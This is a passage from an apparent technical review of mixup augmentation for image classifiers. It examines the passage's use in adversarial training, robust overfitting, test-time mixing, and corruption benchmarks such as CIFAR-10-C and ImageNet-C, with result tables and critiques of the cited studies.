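| 15/255 | 92.4% | 93.7% |

Mixing helps at small radii, where its higher clean accuracy still matters, and hurts slightly at larger ones. Anyone who expects mostly clean images and occasional weak attacks would probably prefer the mixed network.

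Lamb and colleagues attribute the better clean accuracy to simpler networks. They froze each network's internal features and trained a small classifier on top to fit 10,000 random labels, which is easier when the features retain more detail about individual images. The classifier fitted 92% of the labels with ERM features and 97% with features from adversarial training, but only 71% when the adversarial training included Manifold Mixup. In a separate test on clothing images, adversarial training enlarged a network's weights and mixing largely reversed this. These measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't show that simpler features caused the improvement.

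Their explanation of why the weights grow is less convincing. They argue that adversarial perturbations add components to the weights in directions where the training data do not vary. For a linear model under an $\ell_2$ attack, however, the perturbation is parallel to the weights, and training on it shrinks any such component. The argument could hold for the $\ell_\infty$ attack they used, whose perturbation follows the signs of the weights and so need not be parallel to them.

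### The theorem for attacked images

Lamb and colleagues extended the mixup bound to the loss $L_a$ on blends of attacked images. Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the $i$-th training image after the worst perturbation within the ordinary radius. For two classes and the logistic loss, Theorem 1 gives

$$L_a \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon_i}\ell(f(\hat{x}_i+\delta),y_i) + E_1 + E_2, \qquad \epsilon_i = \bar{u}\,c\sqrt{d}\,|\cos(\nabla f(\hat{x}_i),\hat{x}_i)|$$

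Here every attacked image has length at least $c\sqrt{d}$, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of the Taylor approximations. Apart from these errors, the mixed loss is an upper bound on the loss under the ordinary attack followed by a further perturbation of length up to $\epsilon_i$. Lamb and colleagues conclude that mixing should preserve the protection of adversarial training and may add to it.

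As in the original theorem, the radius is at most a fraction $\bar{u}$ of the linearised margin. Here the margin is measured after the attack, so the radius is almost zero for an image that the attack has pushed almost to the boundary. The network must also classify the attacked training images correctly, which is much harder than classifying the clean ones.

Unlike the original theorem, this one includes centring in its stated conditions, meaning that the attacked training images must average to zero. Subtracting the average clean image does not guarantee this. An $\ell_2$ attack on a linear classifier moves every class 1 image against the weight vector and every class 0 image along it. These shifts cancel if the classes are equally large. If 90% of the images belong to class 1, the average moves by 0.8 times the attack radius, in a direction that changes with the weights. Blending may then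 reduce the loss on class 0 images that the attack has left close to the boundary, whereas the proof requires blending to increase it.

Lamb and colleagues standardised each image separately in their experiments. This makes the pixels within an image average to zero but does not centre each pixel across the training set.

Like the original theorem, this one covers only training images, so it does not conflict with the SVHN WideResNet's higher robust test error.

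### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, it usually does no harm to train for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

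| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the deterioration begins soon after the first drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Clean error falls slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the problem.

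The simplest remedy is early stopping, which selects the version of the network that did best on attacked validation images during training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images for validation. The PreActResNet18 they selected had a robust error of 46.9% on the CIFAR-10 test set, almost the same as the lowest error at any point in the run (46.7%).

Early stopping also changed the ranking of published defences. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% under the same attack. A new method therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline to show that it improves robustness.

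Mixup seemed a good candidate for preventing robust overfitting, since it makes memorising individual images harder. Rice and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and got their best results with 1.4. They compared mixup with Cutout, which masks a square of each image, and with training on 500,000 additional images that a standard classifier had labelled.

| Method | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
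|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Additional images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

For early stopping, "final" means the network chosen using the validation images. Mixup reduced robust overfitting, but at the end of training it was still 2.2 points behind early stopping. Its lowest error was 0.4 points below the baseline's, but both figures come from choosing the best checkpoint on the test set. A difference that small gives little reason to prefer mixup.

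Mixup also raised clean error for Rice and colleagues, whereas Lamb and colleagues found that it lowered clean error sharply. The most likely reason is that Rice and colleagues trained only on attacked images, while half of Lamb and colleagues' loss came from clean images. Mixup may help on the clean half and make an already difficult task harder on the attacked half. Applying mixup to only the clean images, then to only the attacked images, would test this.

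The two papers also report very different trade-offs between clean and robust error for a PreActResNet18. The early-stopped network had a robust error of 46.9% under ten steps of PGD and a clean error of 18.2%. The network Lamb and colleagues trained with mixing had a robust error of 55.4% under only seven steps, but a clean error of 10.1%. The training procedures differ too much to tell how much of this difference comes from early stopping. Still, matching the robustness of an adversarially trained baseline means less if that baseline had overfitted.

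### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a setting in which mixup does improve robust accuracy. They kept a running average of the network's weights during training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the current set of weights, and $\theta'$ is the averaged set used for testing. The average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, which is about ten passes through the training set in the experiments.

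Their idea was that averaging works like a vote among recent versions of the network, so it helps most when those versions are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes averaging less useful because the later versions are worse than the earlier ones. An augmentation that keeps robust accuracy steady should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it does not improve any single version.

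The results on CIFAR-10 supported this. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet with TRADES and selected each network by early stopping. Their baseline augmentation shifted each image by a few pixels, and averaging the network's weights raised its robust accuracy only from 53.7% to 54.4%. With CutMix, a single unaveraged network reached about 52.5%, below the baseline, but averaging raised this to 57.5%. Three snapshots from one training run had nearly the same robust accuracy, but on 10,000 images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

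Mixup followed the same pattern with a smaller gain. Without averaging, its best robust accuracy was well below the baseline's. With averaging, it beat the baseline by 0.91 points according to the main text, or by 1.18 points using the appendix's figure of 55.62%. An earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), repeated the two main settings ten times and found a spread of 0.39 points for the baseline and 0.24 for CutMix. Mixup's advantage is therefore probably real, but only about a third of CutMix's.

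These results are consistent with those of Rice and colleagues, who did not average weights. In both papers, mixup slowed robust overfitting but did not produce a clearly better network at any single point in training.

With averaging, mixup worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, and robust accuracy fell as the mixing became stronger. The theorem does not explain this, since its radius grows with $\alpha$ for a given classifier. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that strong mixing causes underfitting, because adversarial training is already hard for the network.

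They also suggest that blending destroys fine detail, whereas CutMix keeps it intact within each patch. As evidence, they tested simple image operations one at a time and found that inverting colours and reducing the number of colour levels both lowered robust accuracy. The colour-level result fits this explanation better than the inversion result, because inverting an image preserves all its edges.

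In the earlier version of the work, Rebuffi and colleagues give another reason, based on how much new material each augmentation provides. For 10,000 augmented images of each kind, they looked for the most similar image among the training set, the test set and the other augmented images. The closest match was a training image for 96% of mixup images, 84% of CutMix images and 30% of real photographs from another collection. By this measure, mixup mostly produces near copies of images the network has already seen.

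### The order of mixing and attacking

Rebuffi and colleagues applied each augmentation before the attack, which they found significantly better than applying it afterwards. Lamb and colleagues attacked the images before blending them. In that order, blending weakens the perturbation wherever the two attacks change a pixel differently. For example, if $\lambda = 0.7$ and the attacks change a pixel by +8/255 in one image and −8/255 in the other, the blended pixel changes by only 3.2/255. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the two changes cancel. The attacks also target the original images, so the remaining perturbation may not be very effective on the blend.

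This could explain some of the difference in robustness between Interpolated Adversarial Training and ordinary adversarial training, but Lamb and colleagues did not compare the two orders.

Adversarially optimised mixup runs PGD through the blending step to look for weak points between training images. Adversarial Vertex Mixup instead extends an image's adversarial perturbation beyond the attack radius to a point called the adversarial vertex, and trains on points between the clean image and that vertex, with softened labels. Because both endpoints come from the same image, this method is closer to adversarial training than to mixup.

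Soft labels change how a network spreads its probabilities, so tests of these methods need more than PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Even for the CutMix WideResNet of Rebuffi and colleagues, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left a robust accuracy of 61.0%. Adding the attack based on differences between class scores lowered this to 57.6%, and the other two attacks lowered it no further. Lamb and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, and most of the differences they found between networks trained with and without mixing are smaller than this 3.4-point drop.

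### Mixing the test image

Mixup normally ends with training. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, proposed using it at test time as well. Their method blends the test image $x$ with several clean images $x_s$, using a fixed $\lambda$, and averages the network's predictions for the blends:

$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_{s,k}\big)$$

If $x$ contains an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, each blend contains only $\lambda\delta$. The blend is also a different image from the one the attacker designed the perturbation for. Pang and colleagues expected both changes to weaken the attack.

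Blending shrinks the evidence for the correct class as well as the perturbation, so the method can only work if it shrinks the effect of the perturbation by more than it shrinks the evidence. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 2 and an attack lowers this to −1. If the clean partners have an average score of zero and $\lambda = 0.5$, the average score of the blends is −0.5, and the classifier is still wrong.

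The size of the difference depends on how the partners are chosen. One version draws them from the class that the network predicts for $x$, and the other from all the remaining classes. Suppose an attack moves all of the network's probability from the correct class to a wrong one, and let $\lambda = 0.6$. In the idealised model of Pang and colleagues, a network trained with mixup is exactly linear between clean images, so the correct class starts with a probability of 0.6 in each blend. Suppose the remaining perturbation then moves an amount $g$ of probability from the correct class to the wrong one.

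- With partners from the predicted class, which is the wrong one, the wrong class receives $0.4 + g$ and the correct class $0.6 - g$. The prediction is right only if $g$ is below 0.1, so the attack must lose 90% of its effect.
- With partners from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, the correct class receives about $0.644 - g$ and the wrong class $g$. The limit rises to 0.32, and the attack only has to lose about two thirds of its effect.

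The second version pays for this on clean images, where the blends lower the network's confidence in the correct class from 1 to 0.6.

An attack designed for the undefended network may well lose some of its effect. An attacker who knows about the blending would design a different perturbation. Pang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reported improved robustness. They argued that blending inputs with random samples from across the dataset would be harder to attack than adding small random noise.

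The defence averages its predictions over random partner images, and an attacker can target this average by computing gradients for many random partners and averaging them. The resulting perturbation works across partners, so changing the partner image gives much less protection.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including Mixup Inference. They circumvented all thirteen, reducing the accuracy of each to substantially below what was originally reported. Nearly all of the defences had already been tested against attacks adapted to them, but those attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the Mixup Inference case that an attack should target the complete defence, including any processing of the input.

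They do not rule out that some version of these techniques could help, but they warn against assuming that adding a defence to adversarial training will improve robustness, because many of the combinations they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone. This warning also applies to combining Mixup Inference with Interpolated Adversarial Training, which Pang and colleagues had presented as compatible.

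### What raised the best results

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues set new records for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among networks trained without outside images. Most of the improvement came from adding a million training images generated by a diffusion model, which had itself been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, under attacks drawn largely from AutoAttack. The larger network has about seven times as many weights as the smaller one.

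| Training images | Augmentation | Smaller WideResNet | Larger WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | Small shifts | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 only | CutMix | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| With generated images | Small shifts | 60.7% | 63.6% |
| With generated images | CutMix | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| With 500,000 outside photographs | Small shifts | 63.1% | 65.9% |
| With 500,000 outside photographs | CutMix | 62.1% | 66.6% |

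None of these networks used mixup. For the larger network, generated images add 6.4 points to the baseline, and CutMix adds only 0.6 more. CutMix lowers the smaller network's robust accuracy when outside photographs are available, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Training on the generated images alone gave better robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real images alone.

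Later networks have beaten these 2021 records. The comparison still suggests that mixup has contributed so little to the records because a blend of two training images gives the network much less new information than an additional image does.

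## Mixup on synthetic corruption benchmarks

Mixup lowers error on synthetically corrupted images, but by much less than augmentations designed with corruptions in mind. On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it delivers between a tenth and two fifths of the improvement that AugMix or PixMix delivers on the same network. That share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{E_{\text{ERM}} - E_{\text{mixup}}}{E_{\text{ERM}} - E_{\text{dedicated}}}$$

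where each $E$ is an error on corrupted test images. The comparison is only fair if one team trained all the networks on the same architecture, as the teams behind AugMix and PixMix both did.

### How AugMix and PixMix alter an image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, average several altered versions of a single image:

1. Apply three random chains of operations to the image. Each chain has one to three steps, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
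2. Average the three results with random weights that add up to one.
3. Average this with the original image, using a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

AugMix keeps the image's original label, so the cat in the earlier example would still be labelled entirely as a cat, rather than 70% cat and 30% dog as with mixup. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur.

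AugMix also has a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions for different versions of an image. Let $p$ be the predicted probabilities for the original image, $p'$ and $p''$ those for two AugMix versions, and $m$ the average of the three. The training loss is

$$\ell(p, y) + \frac{\gamma}{3}\Big(\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(p'\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(p''\,\|\,m)\Big), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

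and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a two-class problem, the average of the three divergences is 0.137. If it gives the same probability each time, the penalty is zero.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with outside pictures chosen for their complex structure. These are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units of a network. In each of up to four rounds, PixMix combines the current image, by addition or multiplication, with either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the original. The weights need not add up to one. Since a fractal belongs to no class in the dataset, the label again stays the same.

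Experiments in both papers that remove parts of the method suggest that averaging is not the most important ingredient. On CIFAR-10-C, a WideResNet has an error of 26.9% with ERM. Applying one random chain of operations to each training image lowers this to 17.0%, averaging several chains lowers it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowers it to 11.2%. The operations alone provide 63% of the gain. Applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues suggest that more mixing makes a blend more likely to resemble a real image of another class, as in the example of the points 0, 1 and 2.

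The PixMix experiment closest to mixup uses ordinary photographs as mixing partners. On CIFAR-100-C, the ERM network has an error of 50.0%. Mixing each image only with altered copies of itself lowers the error to 34.1%, and adding 300,000 unrelated photographs to the mixing set gives 34.5%. With fractals and feature visualisations instead of photographs, the error is 30.5%. Adding photographs thus did not improve on using altered copies alone, which is consistent with the finding by Rebuffi and colleagues that a blend of two photographs contains little new material.

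### Corruption errors on the same networks

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network. The table gives plain average error rates over all corruptions and severities.

| Benchmark | Network | ERM | Mixup | AugMix | Mixup's share of AugMix's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | AllConvNet | 30.8% | 24.6% | 15.0% | 39% |
| | DenseNet | 30.7% | 24.6% | 12.7% | 34% |
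| | WideResNet | 26.9% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 29% |
| | ResNeXt | 27.5% | 22.6% | 10.9% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100-C | AllConvNet | 56.4% | 53.4% | 42.7% | 22% |
| | DenseNet | 59.3% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 20% |
| | WideResNet | 53.3% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 17% |
| | ResNeXt | 53.4% | 51.4% | 34.9% | 11% |

Mixup improves on ERM in every row of the table. Average errors on clean CIFAR-10 images are similar, at 5.4% for ERM, 5.2% for mixup and 5.1% for AugMix.

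Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues used a larger WideResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The next table shows clean error before each slash and corruption error after it. For ImageNet, the corruption error is mCE, which is relative to AlexNet.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix | Mixup's share of AugMix's gain | Mixup's share of PixMix's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
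| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 / 26.4 | 4.2 / 21.0 | 4.3 / 12.4 | 4.2 / 9.5 | 39% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3 / 50.0 | 21.1 / 48.0 | 20.6 / 35.4 | 20.3 / 30.5 | 14% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 23.9 / 78.2 | 22.7 / 72.7 | 22.8 / 71.0 | 22.6 / 65.8 | 76% | 44% |

Mixup compares much better with AugMix on ImageNet, where its 5.5-point reduction in mCE is 76% of AugMix's 7.2-point reduction, but this percentage overstates mixup's relative benefit. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained AugMix without its consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory. In the original AugMix experiments, the full method lowered mCE by 12.2 points, from 80.6 to 68.4, and mixup's 5.5 points would be 45% of that gain. This comparison is rough because the original experiments trained each ResNet-50 from scratch, while the later ones fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet.

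The ranking of mixup and AugMix also depends on the corruptions. On ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, a companion benchmark with ten other corruptions such as overlaid wave patterns and sparkles, the ERM network has an average error of 61.0%. Mixup (55.0%) beats AugMix without its consistency loss (56.5%), and PixMix has a much lower error than both (44.3%).

CutMix has almost no effect on these benchmarks. In the PixMix experiments, its error is 26.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 51.5% on CIFAR-100-C, both slightly worse than ERM. But CutMix outperformed Mixup in adversarial training with averaged weights, so the better way to combine two images depends on the kind of robustness one wants.

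Both teams gave the mixup networks a weaker weight decay than the others (0.0001 instead of 0.0005), following earlier work on mixup. This setting could explain part of the measured difference, but not all of it. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, all networks had a weight decay of 0.0005, and mixup still lowered CIFAR-10-C error by 3.6 points on a WideResNet and 3.8 on a PreActResNet18.

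The same study points out a weakness in the CIFAR benchmarks. At the same nominal severity, a network's accuracy can differ by more than 40 percentage points between corruption types, and at the lowest severity most networks come close to their best accuracy. A few hard corruptions therefore strongly influence differences in average accuracy.

### The part that clean accuracy explains

Mixup's better clean accuracy explains a negligible part of its gain under corruption on the CIFAR datasets. Averaged over the four networks tested by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, corruption raises CIFAR-10 error by 23.6 percentage points for ERM, 18.3 for mixup and 7.4 for AugMix. By this measure, mixup achieves 33% of AugMix's gain over ERM, the same share as without correcting for clean error.

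The WideResNet with equal weight decay gives even clearer evidence. Compared with ERM, mixup lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, but raised its accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 and 4.2 points.

Clean accuracy matters more on ImageNet, where mixup lowers the clean error by 1.2 points. Cutout is a useful control because it lowers the clean error by a similar amount, 1.3 points. Its mCE is 76.9, only 1.3 below ERM's. If better clean accuracy accounts for about that much of mixup's 5.5-point reduction in mCE, roughly 4 points remain unexplained. This estimate assumes that masking part of each image does not itself affect corruption robustness, but on CIFAR-100-C masking raised the error.

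Mixup removed a fifth of the errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it did not make the networks more robust to attack. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues attacked the same networks with 20 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR radius. Mixup had a slightly higher error than ERM, at 93.3% versus 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 97.4% versus 96.8% on CIFAR-100. Any protection that mixup alone gives against multi-step attacks would therefore have to be at radii below 2/255. PixMix lowered the error under attack to 82.1% on CIFAR-10, which still leaves the network highly vulnerable.

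### Noise, blur, weather and digital effects

The next table shows where mixup helps by averaging the ImageNet-C results for individual corruptions within each category. Each entry is the number of points by which a method lowers AlexNet-relative corruption error compared with ERM.

| Category | Cutout | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 27.3 |
| Blur | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
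| Weather | 0.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Digital | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

Mixup helps most on noise and least on blur, where it is less than one point better than Cutout. Better clean accuracy can therefore account for most of its improvement on blurred images. Among individual corruptions, the largest gains are 11 points on reduced contrast, 10 on frost and 9 on Gaussian noise, while frosted-glass blur shows no gain.

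Mixup also falls furthest behind PixMix on noise. The three noise corruptions are a fifth of the benchmark but account for 56% of the difference in mCE between the two methods.

One common explanation of such patterns is spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness and high frequencies describe fine, pixel-level detail. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so blending two photographs mainly changes the low frequencies. Mixup should therefore help against fog and low contrast but do little against noise, which has as much power at high frequencies as at low ones. The earlier analysis of the gradient penalty leads to the same expectation.

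The ImageNet-C results only partly agree with the explanation. Corruptions can be compared by the share of ERM's errors that mixup removes, because AlexNet's error cancels out of that ratio. The share is 15% for contrast and 13% for frost, as the explanation predicts, but it is 11.5% for Gaussian noise and 10% for fog, so mixup does at least as well on the noise as on fog, which is a smooth corruption. Blur is also a problem for the explanation. It removes fine detail and leaves low frequencies largely intact, so a network that relied more on low frequencies should cope with it well.

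ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ offers a cleaner comparison, because it has two noise corruptions that differ mainly in frequency. Mixup lowers the error on brown noise, which is mostly low-frequency, from 45% to 38%, a relative reduction of 16%. On blue noise, which is mostly high-frequency, the error falls only from 62% to 58%, a relative reduction of 6%. Frequency does seem to matter when the corruption is a pattern laid over the image.

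Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured sensitivity to frequency directly by adding one wave pattern at a time to every CIFAR-10 test image. The ERM network was robust to low-frequency patterns, but its error exceeded 80% for high-frequency ones. AugMix was far more robust at middle and high frequencies. They did not run this test on a mixup network, although it would answer the question better than the corruption averages do.

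A different grouping of the corruptions fits the ImageNet-C results better. Eight corruptions (noise, weather and contrast) change pixel values in place, and mixup lowers the corruption error on these by 7.8 points on average. The four blurs and elastic distortion move or smear the image content, and mixup's average gain on these is 2.2 points. Mixup's blends resemble the first group because they show each photograph at reduced contrast beneath an unrelated overlay, with everything in its original place. AugMix, which averages shifted and rotated copies of an image, gains 5.6 points on the second group. This grouping is based on the results it explains, so it needs a test on other data. ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ gives it little support, since mixup removes 8% of the errors on that benchmark's refraction effect, close to its average of 10%.

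### Mixup in distillation

The distillation experiment in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* used four large teacher networks, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Each teacher trained a copy of the same small student, a MobileNet with about 2.6 million weights. Training the students used only blended images, with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each student learned to match its teacher's predictions for the blends, without the true labels. The test covered six corruptions from CIFAR-100-C.

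The table shows average accuracy over the five severities for the baseline student, and the change in percentage points for students of three of the teachers.

| Test images | Baseline accuracy | ConvNeXt-Large teacher | ResNet152V2 teacher | ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1% | +5.3 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| Contrast | 60.8% | +19.1 | +9.0 | +10.3 |
| Motion blur | 60.1% | +11.0 | +6.3 | +3.7 |
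| Fog | 69.0% | +10.9 | +5.8 | +3.1 |
| JPEG compression | 52.1% | +4.2 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.4% | +6.8 | +9.3 | +5.5 |
| Pixelation | 52.9% | +1.5 | −0.5 | −4.7 |

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* attributes the large gains on fog and contrast to the smoothness of the blends. But whether students gained more on fog or on noise depends on the teacher. Students of the two strongest teachers, ConvNeXt-Large and a vision transformer, gained more on fog, while the other two gained more on noise. The comparison also depends on the measure, because the baseline gets almost 85% of the noisy images wrong and so has more errors to correct. As a share of the baseline's errors, all four students improved more on fog.

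The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most informative because its clean accuracy is almost the same as the baseline's, so its gains on contrast and noise cannot come from being a better classifier in general. It does worse on pixelation, where its accuracy at the highest severity is 14.1%, compared with 19.5% for the baseline. The study attributes this loss to training on smooth blends, but on ImageNet-C ordinary mixup removed 7% of the errors on pixelated images.

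The experiment cannot isolate how much of any gain comes from mixup. The paper describes the baseline in one place as a student trained with mixup but no teacher, and in another as a student trained without mixup. If the baseline used mixup, the gains measure the effect of the teacher; if it did not, they combine the effects of the teacher and mixup. A student distilled on unblended images would separate the two effects, but the corruption tests do not include one. The pixelation figures for the two strongest teachers are identical from the second severity level upwards, which suggests a copying error.

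### NoisyMix and the role of noise

Since noise accounts for most of mixup's shortfall against PixMix, adding noise during training is an obvious remedy. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, blend two images, or their features at a hidden layer of the network, and then perturb the blend:

$$(1 + \sigma_1 \xi_1)\odot\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x'\big) + \sigma_2 \xi_2$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random noise, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ set the noise levels. NoisyMix also trains on AugMix images and has a consistency loss that compares the predictions for a blend of two originals with those for a blend of their AugMix versions.

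The combination works very well. The study with equal weight decay trained all three methods on two networks, with these error rates:

| Network | Benchmark | ERM | Mixup | NoisyMix | Mixup's share of NoisyMix's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-10-C | 24.6% | 20.8% | 8.5% | 24% |
| | CIFAR-100-C | 50.6% | 46.7% | 28.4% | 18% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10-C | 25.6% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 22% |
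| | CIFAR-100-C | 55.5% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 20% |

NoisyMix is a poor test of what noise contributes, however, because AugMix alone accounts for most of this improvement. In the AugMix experiments, a WideResNet reached 11.2% error on CIFAR-10-C without any noise, and 13.3% with mixup added. The further drop from 11.2% to 8.5% or 9.5% could come from the noise, from mixing hidden features or from training twice as long. To isolate the effect of the noise, one would train NoisyMix once as designed and once with $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 0$, and compare the two networks on each corruption. Erichson and colleagues report that NoisyMix is over 4% more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but that difference also combines the effects of noise and mixing.

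Training with noise has an additional advantage on these benchmarks because three of the 15 corruptions are themselves noise. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues list noise-based methods separately for this reason. Training on speckle noise gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 72.7, the same as mixup. On ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, however, the listed error for speckle noise is 62.1%, slightly worse than ERM and well behind mixup's 55.0%. The 62.1% figure appears twice in the same row of the results, so it may be a mistake. If it is correct, only mixup's gain on ImageNet-C carries over to the other corruptions in ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$.

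Erichson and colleagues also extend the mixup theorem. For small displacements and low noise, the NoisyMix loss is, up to an approximation error, at least an adversarial loss plus a consistency term and further penalties. They conclude that NoisyMix favours robustness to common corruptions, but this inference is weak because lowering the adversarial loss does not reliably help with corruptions. In the PixMix experiments, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 raised mCE on ImageNet-C from 78.2 to 92.6, although much of the increase comes from the model's 45.5% error on clean images.

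Erichson and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces robustness to common corruptions because it protects against high-frequency perturbations but makes models more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. However, on CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured a lower average error with adversarial training (27.2%) than with ERM (29.0%), even though adversarial training tripled the clean error.

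### The trade-off with calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

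*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which first appeared in 2025 and which its authors have since revised, reports that the mixing settings with strong corruption robustness can have much worse calibration. Its most direct evidence comes from PreActResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different mixing strengths:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images |
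|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 24.6% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 23.0% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 21.6% | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.6 | 21.3% | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 20.8% | 14.7% | 12.6% |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 lowers the corruption error by 2.2 points but makes the ECE on clean images almost six times as large. At $\alpha = 0.2$, all three measures are better than with ERM, and the same is true on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, mixup is better calibrated than ERM at every strength, so the trade-off mainly concerns clean images. All of these results come from a single random seed, so the large jump between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$ would be worth checking with more seeds.

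The miscalibration on clean images is mostly underconfidence. At $\alpha = 1$ the network classifies 95.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate, 4.3 points, to ECE, so at least 10.4 of the 14.7 points must come from predictions that are right more often than their confidence implies. Mixup's softer predictions hurt calibration on clean images but help on corrupted ones, where an ERM network remains confident while its accuracy drops.

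Strong mixing harms calibration more with NoisyMix. On CIFAR-10-C, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 increases its ECE from 4.2% to 21.2% while its error stays at 8.5%, so weaker mixing improves calibration here without reducing accuracy.

The study's remedy is mixup training with an added penalty on the size of the loss gradient. On a WideResNet at $\alpha = 1$, the penalty lowered the ECE from 21.0% to 12.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 16.7% to 9.7% on corrupted ones, and it slightly reduced the corruption error. The ECE on clean images was still almost four times ERM's 3.2%. Another way to counter underconfidence is to train on unblended images alongside the blends, as the variant RegMixup does.

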